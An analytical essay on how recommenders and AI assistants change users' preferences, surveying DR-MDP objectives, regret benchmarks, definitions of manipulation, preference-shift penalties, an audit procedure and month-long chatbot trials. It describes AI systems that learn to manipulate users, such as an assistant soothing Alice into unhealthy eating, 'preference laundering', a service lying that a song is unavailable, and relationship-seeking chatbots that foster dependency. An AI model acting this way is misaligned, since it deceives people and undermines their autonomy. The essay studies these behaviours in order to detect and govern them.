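With the privileged objective, the designer picks one self as the right judge, perhaps the person as they would be if they were well informed and free of bias. If the choice is right, there is nothing wrong with the objective. But the numbers in the model may not be enough to make the choice. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with Diana's later self and Bob's earlier one,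 and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. This is a problem for all eight objectives, and I think it is the best reason to doubt that a ninth formula would settle the question.

One compromise, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew and discussed by Carroll and colleagues, is to take a weighted average of the selves' utilities. For five plays, the newcomer prefers D by 20 points and the practised listener prefers C by 10, so C wins only if the practised listener gets more than two thirds of the weight. Someone still has to set the weights, and the two selves' utilities must again be on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's plans may become inconsistent if they reset the weights at each decision.

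ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, needs no common scale, because each self only compares the plan with inaction by its own standards. It works well for someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues study, at least one self objects to each plan other than inaction. The sated listener objects to every play of A, and the newcomer objects to every play of C. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If the alternative to the service were silence, worth 0 to everyone, all eight playlists would pass and the objective would not help the system choose among them.

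### How the length of a session changes the answer

Under the real-time objective, D is one point ahead over four rounds and C is one point ahead over five. C's lead then keeps growing, because every play of C after the second earns 2 points more than a play of D. Over n rounds, C earns 8n − 9 and D earns 6n, so C is ahead by 791 to 600 after a hundred rounds.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. They consider a user who starts in an original state and can be moved by a certain action to an influenced state, from which nothing moves them back. There are finitely many situations and no randomness. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward from the influenced user than it could ever earn without influence. Then, if the session is long enough, every plan that maximises the real-time objective influences the user, because reaching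 the influenced state loses a fixed amount of reward while the gain grows with every round. C has three user states instead of two, but the same argument applies. The loss is 5 and the gain is 2 a round, so the total gain exceeds the loss in the third round after the taste is in place.

The theorem applies whether or not the user would object, so it covers both Bob's case and a language course that is dull for a month and enjoyable afterwards.

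Short horizons prevent some kinds of influence but can encourage others. A system that trains on sessions of ten steps can't discover a strategy that takes twenty. But in the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, a short horizon causes the harm, because a misleading headline gets a good response now and lowers the reader's trust in what comes next. Suppose a trusting reader gives 10 points for clickbait and 8 for ordinary news. After clickbait, the reader is disillusioned and gives 1 point for more clickbait or 4 for news, and a round of news restores their trust. A system that maximises only the current round's points will alternate between the two and earn 14 points every two rounds. A system that looks further ahead will stick to news and earn 16, until the last round, when it will serve clickbait because there are no later rounds for the loss of trust to affect.

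YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that this could create an incentive for slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence the user.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session chooses one video at a time, but its predictions include everything the user will watch afterwards. If engineers keep retraining it on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the plan that is best over the whole session. Theorem 1 is then relevant to it, even though its builders may think of it as myopic.

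### The objective inside a regret benchmark

Researchers who never discuss these objectives still choose one when they decide how to score their algorithms. An algorithm's regret is measured against an ideal player, so it depends on what that player is trying to do. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) compares several ideal players for items whose reward depends on the time since their last use. For example, a television advertisement is of little use to a customer who has just bought a television, but may be useful years later.

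One ideal player knows all the rewards and picks the best complete sequence. Regret against this player measures how far an algorithm falls short of the best real-time total. A second ideal player takes the user in whatever state the algorithm has left them and picks the best item for the next round only. Regret against this player is called instantaneous regret, and it assumes the myopic objective. Lookahead regret is in between, with an ideal player who starts from the user's actual state and plans a fixed number of rounds ahead.

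The choice of evaluation can reverse the ranking of two sequences. AAB has an instantaneous regret of zero, because each song was the best available at the time. ABA has an instantaneous regret of 0.5, because the system played B, which gave 7.5, when A would have given 8. Measured against the best complete sequence, ABA has no regret and AAB has a regret of 1.

For an acquired taste, the gap can be much larger. Suppose a system plays D for 100 rounds and we score it by looking four rounds ahead at a time. The user is still a newcomer at the start of each block, so the best four rounds are all D. The system therefore has no regret, although it has missed 191 points on the real-time total. This measure can't detect a change that becomes worthwhile only after its window ends.

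Researchers use short windows mainly because long ones are hard to compute. Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find the best sequence for five items over 30 rounds. With windows of up to 15 rounds, they needed at most two seconds and got a similar total reward. A short window may therefore lose little reward under satiation, but their experiment did not include rewards that rise with use.

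Other benchmarks use a player who sticks to one arm. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) uses one for a platform where success with one arm attracts more users who like that arm. Always playing the best arm is close to optimal in the very long run, but may not be over a fixed number of rounds. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder point out that this benchmark is a poor standard for satiation. The best single song in our example is A, with a total of 25, so a system that played ABA would have a regret of −1.5.

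A further choice is which user judges the single arm. Under the standard definition, we keep the history that the algorithm produced and calculate what the other arm would have earned in each round. If the system played D five times, the user was a newcomer throughout, so C would have earned 2 in each round and 10 in total, and the system has no regret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that this definition is flawed when rewards react to past actions and replaces it with policy regret, which is calculated as if the other arm had been played from the start. C would then have earned 31, and the system has a regret of 1. This clearly corrects the arithmetic, but in this example it also replaces the newcomer's verdict on C with the real-time verdict. A newcomer who doesn't want to acquire the taste might prefer the old definition.

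Some benchmarks contain no evaluation by the user. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models a system that shows a menu of several items, from which the user picks one. The user's preferences depend on their past picks and determine how likely they are to choose each item. But the rewards belong to the recommender and might be purchases or advertising revenue. Regret compares the recommender's total reward with what it would have earned from the best mix of picks in some target set.

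A larger target set makes the standard more demanding and requires more power over the user. Agarwal and Brown prove that, for users whose liking for items generally grows with familiarity and who give more weight to recent picks, an algorithm can compete with almost every possible mix of items, with average regret per round shrinking towards zero. This guarantees good performance for the recommender, but it also means that the system can steer users towards almost any pattern of consumption that yields high reward.

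Li and colleagues compare their algorithm for health prompts with a player who knows exactly how each person's response fades and recovers. The total they use measures how effective the prompts are. Walking more may well be good for someone, but the total doesn't include whether they wanted the phone to keep prompting them.

### Where the objectives agree

On the fixed-preference reading, most of these disagreements disappear. Once the state of the world, s, includes past plays, every self gives the same scores, so the real-time, final, initial, natural shifts and privileged objectives all lead to ABA. The constrained objective does too, because the cognitive state θ never changes and so the constraint rules nothing out. ParetoUD only has to satisfy one evaluation, so it also selects the best plan. For five plays of C or D, these seven objectives all lead to C.

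Only the myopic objective is different. It leads to AAB and D, and falls one point short in both cases. This gap comes from a lack of planning, not a disagreement about what the user wants. It can disappear when the items are alike. Leqi and colleagues prove that if every item has the same base reward and satiation parameters, taking the highest immediate reward also gives the highest total.

To get this agreement, a designer has to move satiation out of θ. If it stays there, the constrained objective still treats each play of A as an influence on the user, and the listener gets BBA instead of ABA and loses 1.5 points.

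The selves need to share a scale as well as a ranking. In the example where both selves want the system to leave them alone, the initial objective favours doing so, while the real-time and final objectives favour influence. If the same-sequence test shows that a user's ranking does not change, a designer can avoid this problem by scoring whole sequences with one self's numbers. Adding up ratings from different moments would bring the problem back if the user had started giving higher ratings to the same things.

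On the change reading, the objectives disagree because the person's selves at different times disagree. Over four plays, the final objective favours C by 32 to 24, while the real-time objective favours D. Over five plays, the real-time objective also favours C, but the initial, natural shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives still favour D. The real-time objective favours C by only one point in total across five ratings, so the advantage would vanish if the model overestimated each rating by 0.2.

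## Judging whether a system has manipulated its user

Suppose a music service plays item C five times to a newcomer who would otherwise have heard item D. The service has changed what the newcomer enjoys, but it may not have manipulated them. A language teacher also changes what students enjoy, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. Researchers can measure influence, at least in principle, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. To call it manipulation, we also have to judge how the system influenced the user and whether the user had good reason to object.

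### Influence compared with doing nothing

In the DR-MDP framework, Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A person's cognitive state θ can still change under inaction, and the probabilities of the various sequences of states make up what they call the natural reward evolution. Over H rounds, a policy π influences the person's reward function if it changes these probabilities:

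P(θ(0), θ(1), …, θ(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ(0), θ(1), …, θ(H−1) | inaction)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If inaction means that the radio plays D, the real-time objective creates this incentive over five rounds, because playing only C is best. Over four rounds it does not, since playing only D is best.

The definition covers more than deliberate steering. A system that picks songs at random still influences the user if its picks lead to different tastes than the radio would have. So does a service that prevents a change in taste, for example by keeping the newcomer at home with D when they would have heard C at a friend's house. An older definition, the instrumental control incentive, applies only when a system can raise its score through the change. A system that follows the initial objective gains nothing from the would-be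 poet's dislike of the writing life, but its best plan causes that dislike, so it has an incentive for influence only under the wider definition.

The definition mentions only θ, so if the modeller records past plays in the world state s, nothing the service plays counts as influence. We can make "influence" neutral between the two readings by applying the same comparison to the whole user state, including satiation levels and acquired tastes. Every play of song A before the last round then counts as influence under both readings, so most influence is harmless.

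### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Micah Carroll, the first author of the DR-MDP paper, had earlier written *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) with a different group. The paper sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Carroll and colleagues find problems with each and don't settle on a definition of their own.

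A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Engineers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. For a recommender, an arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's later state, and another from that state to later rewards, so the system can increase its reward by changing the user's state. But a system may never learn to exploit this incentive. It can also manipulate people without one; for example, a language model may imitate manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data.

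Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that do so by accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. One promising test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An engineer could retrain the music service on simulated users who never come to like C. If the service then stops playing C, it had been playing C for the sake of the later rewards. A good tutoring program would give the same result, since it would drop exercises that taught nothing. Intent to influence is therefore not enough for manipulation.

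Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warn against tying manipulation so closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can work even when the person is aware of it. A guilt trip doesn't fit well under coercion either, if coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable option, because the person could have refused. Covertness is also hard to measure. If a researcher asks users whether an app tried to change their taste, the question itself may prompt them to answer yes.

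Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Compared with D, five plays of C leave the user one point better off on the fixed-preference reading and 20 points worse off by the newcomer's current valuation. Harm is therefore the only one of the four marks that we can't assess without choosing a reading. Some apparent manipulation may also do no harm. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort, although critics say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

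Laws also differ over intent, which market manipulation requires in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeability would work much as it does in negligence law, so this test suits a recommender that nobody designed to change users' tastes. The same paper argues that small harms add up. Someone who spends an evening on a platform may lose only the chance to do the laundry, but years of such evenings are a serious loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

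### What a critic can object to on each reading

On the fixed-preference reading, a service that plays C five times gives the user the sequence they already preferred, so a critic needs another reason to object.

The service may have hidden a better option. If an item E always gives 7 points, but the service leaves it off the menu because C's publisher pays for plays, the user gets 31 points instead of 35. The service may also have chosen a sequence that the user would have refused. A user with time for only four rounds gets 23 points from C and 24 from D. A service that knows this and plays C anyway, hoping the user will stay longer, goes against the user's ranking.

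Deception is a different kind of complaint, because it can leave the user no worse off. Suppose a listener has just heard song A and wants to hear it again. The service falsely says that A is unavailable, plays B, and then plays A, so the listener gets ABA, their favourite playlist. A history preference ranks only sequences of consumption, so ABA totals 26.5 with or without the lie. Anyone who adopts the fixed-preference reading therefore needs a separate rule against deception.

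On the change reading, a critic can object to the change itself, even if the service told no lies and hid nothing. The newcomer may not want to become someone who prefers C to D. Their objection counts but doesn't settle the matter, because the practised listener's view counts too.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified, which on the change reading is a reason to suspect manipulation. The fixed-preference reading requires us to ask what she wanted all along. If she always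 ranked a healthy life first, the assistant took advantage of her weak self-control. But if eating without worry always mattered more to her, it served her, provided it told her the truth about the risks.

A user's earlier self may not object to a change in preferences if they asked for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone may ask a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. Similarly, a newcomer may ask a music service to teach them to like C. Approval they give after much listening is weaker evidence against manipulation than that request, because the service's influence may have produced the approval.

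### The conspiracy theorist and the personal trainer

Judging whether a system has manipulated its user depends heavily on facts outside the rewards, as two cases show. Bob is a potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana has an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Both cases have the following rewards for a round.

| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content or nudges |
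|---|---|---|
| Bob at first, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted, or Diana once energised | −100 | 100 |

In both cases, the system's action moves the person into the second row or keeps them there, and doing nothing returns them to the first. Both selves judge all rounds.

The rewards and the transitions between states are the same for Bob and Diana, so no rule that uses only these, however complicated, can recommend leaving Bob alone but nudging Diana.

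It is unclear whether the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues worry that nudging her is paternalistic and mark it as hard to assess, but they think leaving her alone is roughly acceptable. However, the argument needs only one pair of stories with the same numbers and different verdicts. Someone who would leave Diana alone might still approve of an app that prompts a patient to do painful exercises after surgery, if the patient is glad of the prompts once the exercises start to work.

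A fuller description of the cases could include the fact that conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, which exercise doesn't do to Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description would separate the two cases, but they doubt that a designer could collect everything relevant, especially in the form of rewards. Bob and Diana could give the same numbers even if both reported their rewards sincerely, since two people need not use the same scale.

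The rewards can also leave out the purpose of an action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may support the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, concludes that evaluators can't identify manipulation by detecting influence alone, and must also ask whether the influence serves the user's own goals.

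When goals change, that question has more than one answer. Nudging serves the energised Diana's goals but goes against the tired Diana's. A system may also have shaped the goals an evaluator uses to judge it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual shift of users' preferences towards a system's own objectives. Once the shift is complete, the system can serve those objectives while appearing to give users what they want.

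### Penalties on induced shifts

Some researchers would rather have a system measure the preference shifts it causes and penalise those that look suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Before a new recommender is deployed, a neural network predicts how it would change users' preferences. The network learns from records of what users saw and chose, using an assumed formula that links preferences to choices. The method then compares the predicted shift with "safe" shifts, which the designer has decided to trust.

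They tried two kinds of safe shift. One is no shift at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is the shift that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which stands in for how users would develop without the system. For the items that users actually choose, the distance between the predicted shift and a safe one is

D = sum over rounds of (value to the shifted user − value to the user after the safe shift)

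The penalised objective adds up three scores for the same items: how the user values them at the time, how the initial user would value them, and how a user of the random recommender would value them. All three had equal weight in the experiments.

The experiments used simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. Users behaved more predictably at certain points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. One kind of recommender optimized only for immediate engagement, while the other used reinforcement learning, which finds the choices that bring the most long-run reward by trial and error. For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them with full knowledge of the users' preferences.

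| Recommender | Value to the user at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value after random recommendations | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users into one region of the circle, where they highly valued items that their initial selves would have valued at about nothing. The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but for the long-term recommender it was about 30 percent, which few companies would accept willingly. When they instead trained the recommenders on the neural network's imitation of users, the loss was about 14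 percent, and the penalised recommender again had a much higher sum.

The higher sums show that a recommender can learn to avoid the penalised shifts, but not that those shifts are the manipulative ones, because the researchers used the same three scores to train the recommenders and to judge them. They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would exploit its incentive to shift preferences, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real users.

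The method rewards ordinary satiation rather than penalising it, even though satiation moves users away from their initial state. The distance D is positive only when the influenced user likes the items more than the safe user would, and a fall in enjoyment makes it negative. For example, three plays of song A are worth 25 to the listener at the time and 30 to the fresh listener, so D is −5. The table applies the three equally weighted scores to both running examples. For the third score, a random recommender chooses between A and B, or between C and D, with equal probability.

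| Plan | User at the time | Initial user | User of a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 25 | 30 | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| ABA | 26.5 | 27.5 | 26 | 80 |
| Five plays of C | 31 | 10 | 23.5 | 64.5 |
| Five plays of D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

A service that maximised the sum would play AAA and wear the song out, because two of the three judges are less tired of A than the actual listener. It would also never introduce anyone to C, whether C was conspiracy content or difficult but rewarding jazz. The penalty was meant to address the worry that systems make users easier to please, and it works best for that purpose. Penalising the absolute size of the change would count satiation against the service, but it would also discourage the service from playing A at all. If a modeller adopts the fixed-preference reading and records past plays in s, all three judges give the same score, so the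 penalty has no effect.

Choosing the random baseline is also a value judgement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the case of users who would have become more polarised without the system. A penalty that treats this shift as safe would discourage the system from helping them avoid it.

### Successful conditioning and ordinary teaching

Each reading faces a serious objection about manipulation. The objection to the fixed-preference reading is that it can excuse any conditioning that succeeds. In one study that Curmei and colleagues review, researchers used incentives such as shipping costs and delivery times to steer shoppers between two online shops, and a significant fraction followed the incentives. A music service could similarly condition its users to respond to C, then write down a preference over histories with C at the top. More effective conditioning would raise the later rewards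 and strengthen the excuse.

The reply is that the fixed-preference reading is a claim about which sequence the user ranked highest before the conditioning began, so a function fitted afterwards is not evidence for it. If newcomers who know what to expect still rank D above C, the defence fails. This reply seems right, but it makes the defence much harder to use, because a service would have to show how users ranked complete sequences before the first play, and an ordinary log doesn't record that.

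Critics of the change reading object that it would count teaching and variety as manipulation. A teacher tries to change what pupils value, and a service that plays B to give the listener a rest from A also changes the listener's state. Some researchers do classify all intentional influence as manipulation, so that they don't have to decide which influence is harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it couldn't.

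An advocate of the change reading can reply that a change can be open to judgement without being wrong. Pupils who enrol in a course have agreed to the change. Listeners who want a rest from A agree with their later selves about the best playlist. The reading also doesn't require a system to protect the earlier self from every change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximised his initial evaluations would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

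Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk in a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V, and its influence on the user in each round is

change in V = α(M − V)

The constant α sets how strongly the assistant influences the user. Suppose a user's position on some value has moved from 0 to 1, but the assistant's estimate has reached only 0.2. With α = 0.5, the assistant pulls the user back by 0.4. It makes change harder for the user because its estimate is still close to their old position. In the simulations, strong influence that didn't adapt left people with values that no longer suited their circumstances. The model uses no data from real users, but it illustrates why preserving someone's preferences can also be a way of influencing them.

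The reply is less convincing when someone has not agreed to a change and can't yet imagine it. A child who has never read a novel can't give informed consent to becoming a reader. Most of us approve of teaching the child anyway, more because we are confident that reading is worthwhile than because of any preference the child has.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will inevitably shape what people want and ask how to govern the process. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, restricts the policies a system may use with what they call meta-preferences. Two of the five are the limits described earlier, on dissatisfaction in hindsight and on the size of preference shifts. The other three are:

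- Inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. For example, someone may take on more work to support their family and find that the hours undermine family life.
- Epistemic integrity, which requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty, which tells a system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

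Unlike a rule that uses only rewards, these constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Epistemic integrity rules out the conspiracy content because it increases Bob's factual errors, whereas a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any false beliefs. The limit on dissatisfaction in hindsight would not protect Bob by itself, because the converted Bob is content with what happened. Kanwal and Tran apply epistemic integrity to factual error and not to moral disagreement, so it would not help if the system changed Bob's values without misinforming him.

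The limit on preference shifts applies to both the difference from a baseline at each moment and the total difference over time. The baseline can vary with the setting, and Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for education. Changing the baseline can reverse the result for C. Five plays of C cause a large shift compared with a radio that plays D, but none compared with a tutor who would have played C every time. With the tutor as the baseline, a service that plays only D causes the shift instead.

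Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of conflict and error for others to choose. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if someone is already heading towards harm, as with addiction. Designers who use the framework still have to make these judgements, but they have to write each one down, which is an improvement on a single reward that hides them all.

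### An audit in five steps

An auditor can use these ideas to investigate a particular complaint, such as one from a newcomer whom a service moved from D to C. The auditor needs to know how the service obtained the user's later approval before weighing it, because approval obtained by deception is weak evidence.

1. **Set the baseline.** Decide what would have happened without the service. For a news feed, the alternative might be posts in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Then estimate how far the user's state differs from that course, ideally by comparing users whom the service assigned at random to different versions. If it doesn't differ under any reasonable baseline, the service may have tried to manipulate the user but didn't succeed. This measurement does not depend on the reading.

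2. **Examine the means.** Look for false statements, hidden options and obstacles to leaving, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Check true statements too, since someone can keep a traveller off a plane by mentioning only recent crashes. Kanwal and Tran separate what an algorithm chooses from how designers present it, which helps the auditor to find out who is responsible. Deception is a fault on both readings, even if the user ends up with their favourite sequence.

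3. **Find out what the user foresaw.** Use records from before the change if they exist. A newcomer who expected to grow fond of C and asked for it has little to complain about on either reading. If they expected it and refused, the service overrode them on both readings, and any model that gives them a fixed preference for C is wrong. The readings differ if the newcomer had no idea what would happen. On the fixed-preference reading, the auditor asks how they would have ranked the sequences with accurate information. On the change reading, it is also a fault that the service gave them no chance to object to becoming a different kind of listener.

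4. **Ask for the user's later view.** Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened, but they warn that platforms can have a conflict of interest in acting on the answers. This step depends heavily on the reading. On the fixed-preference reading, the answer should match the user's informed ranking from before, and a mismatch counts against the reading. On the change reading, it is the testimony of one self among several. It deserves less weight if the service used bad means or, as with Bob, if the earlier self would have rejected the change with full information.

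5. **Test whether the change is reversible.** Let the user stop for a while, and see whether their state returns to its earlier course and what it costs them to go back. Satiation with song A fades, while the taste for C stays. In the DR-MDP example, Bob recovers as soon as the system stops, just as Diana does, but a real convert may not. *Responsible Personalisation* adds that even a brief interaction can lead someone to a decision, such as whether to trust a robot, that is hard to undo. On the fixed-preference reading, a lasting change matters mainly because the model of the user might be wrong. On the change reading it matters more, because the self who objected may never return.

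## What trials with AI assistants show about changing rewards

Several groups of researchers have randomly assigned people to use different versions of a chatbot for up to four weeks. Here the item is a conversation instead of a song, and the rewards that change are people's ratings of it. The researchers also measured how attached people became and whether they wanted more conversations.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

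Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in becoming close to the user. They controlled how much of this each person got with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made it more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

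In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people joined a separate trial, in which they talked to a model once and answered more questions after a month without it.

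The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (positive strengths) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (negative strengths) in the main trial.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Difference stayed about the same |
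| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose by 1.9 a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Feeling fell by 1.7 a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The difference in engagingness narrowed because ratings of relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Between the first conversation and the twentieth, the former fell by about 3 points and the latter rose by nearly 4. The trial therefore contains mild versions of both song A and item C, since people grew tired of the friendly model and came to find the cold one more engaging. Helpfulness ratings didn't change in the same way, so participants had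 probably not just become stricter with the scales.

If both trends had continued at the same rate, the relationship-avoiding models would have caught up after about eleven more conversations. A company that tested each version in a single conversation would see an 11-point advantage for the relationship-seeking one and release it. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers usually collect the preferences they train on from single interactions, when relationship-seeking models are most appealing.

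Ratings, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was at moderate strength, around 0.5, and were lower at full strength. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of about 0.28, so many people may already be using assistants close to the most appealing strength.

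### Liking and wanting

To interpret these results, Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can change without the other. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory that drugs can make certain dopamine systems in the brain more sensitive for a long time in some people, who then "want" the drug more without liking it more.

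In the chatbot trial, the researchers measured liking by combining ratings of how engaging and how likeable the model was. They measured wanting by how far people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then fitted a trend to each person's answers. Both measures rose for 45 percent of participants and fell for 18 percent. For 14 percent, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23 percent, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency.

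The 23 percent figure means little by itself, because a slight drift in someone's answers is enough to put them in one group or another. Comparing the randomly assigned models is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed falling liking and growing sadness. The number drops to 11 if we compare people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

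Sadness is a doubtful measure of "wanting" as the addiction theory uses the term. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that the word is in quotation marks because it differs from the everyday term and need not involve a conscious goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes it as an urge triggered by cues, whereas ordinary wanting has an object that the person can state. Someone who agrees that they feel sad is reporting a conscious feeling, which may occur without an urge or a goal.

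Sadness also rose mostly in the final week. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" meant a break for the weekend, but in the last week it meant losing daily access to the model. Someone whose attachment had not changed since the first week could still be sadder about losing access than about a weekend break. This applies to every version of the model, so it doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones, but that difference was small.

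Nearly all of these measures are self-reports. The exception is a choice participants made at the end, when the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend a little more of their own time saying goodbye. In the main trial, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, and people who complete a month of conversations may be more likely to say goodbye anyway. Within the main trial, this choice did not differ clearly between participants who used relationship-seeking models and those who used relationship-avoiding ones.

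### Three explanations of the same month

We would expect falling enjoyment and growing sadness from a habit stock under fixed preferences, as in Baucells and Sarin's model. Suppose a conversation is worth 10 to a newcomer and a day without one is worth 0. After a month, a conversation might be worth 7 and a day without one −5. The person enjoys each conversation less, but the difference between having one and not having one has grown from 10 to 12. One unchanging preference over histories can produce all four numbers. That same preference might rank a month with no conversations highest, so the chatbot could still have left the person worse off. This explanation fits the relationship-avoiding models less well, because people found them more engaging over time even as their sadness grew. A habit should fade during a break, but the main trial ended with the last conversation, so we don't know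 whether the sadness lasted.

Alternatively, the month may have changed what participants wanted from AI. Those who had relationship-seeking models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the separate trial, a single conversation had no clear effect on this rating a month later. However, participants were predicting what they would do, which can differ from what they want. A smoker can confidently predict that he will smoke next year while wishing that he wouldn't. The relationship-seeking models also moved people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by 14 points, and raised their belief that AI systems are actually conscious by 5 points. Someone might now look for company from AI because a chatbot talked about its feelings and experiences. Their fundamental preference for company could be unchanged, and only their belief about where to find it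 would be new, and possibly false.

It is also possible that neither signal measures a preference. Participants rated the model from "boring" to "engaging", but people often prefer the more boring of two things, such as a dull but careful accountant. People can also be sad that something is ending without wanting it to continue, as a traveller can be on the last day of a holiday. If so, both signals could change while participants' rankings of what to do next, and of whole months, stayed the same.

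Kirk and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by asking participants to rank whole months. The options might be four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, four weeks with a relationship-avoiding one, two weeks of each, and four weeks with neither. Participants would read sample conversations and rank the options before starting, then rank them again on the last day and a month later. Before the first ranking, a random half would also see how earlier participants' enjoyment and sadness had changed.

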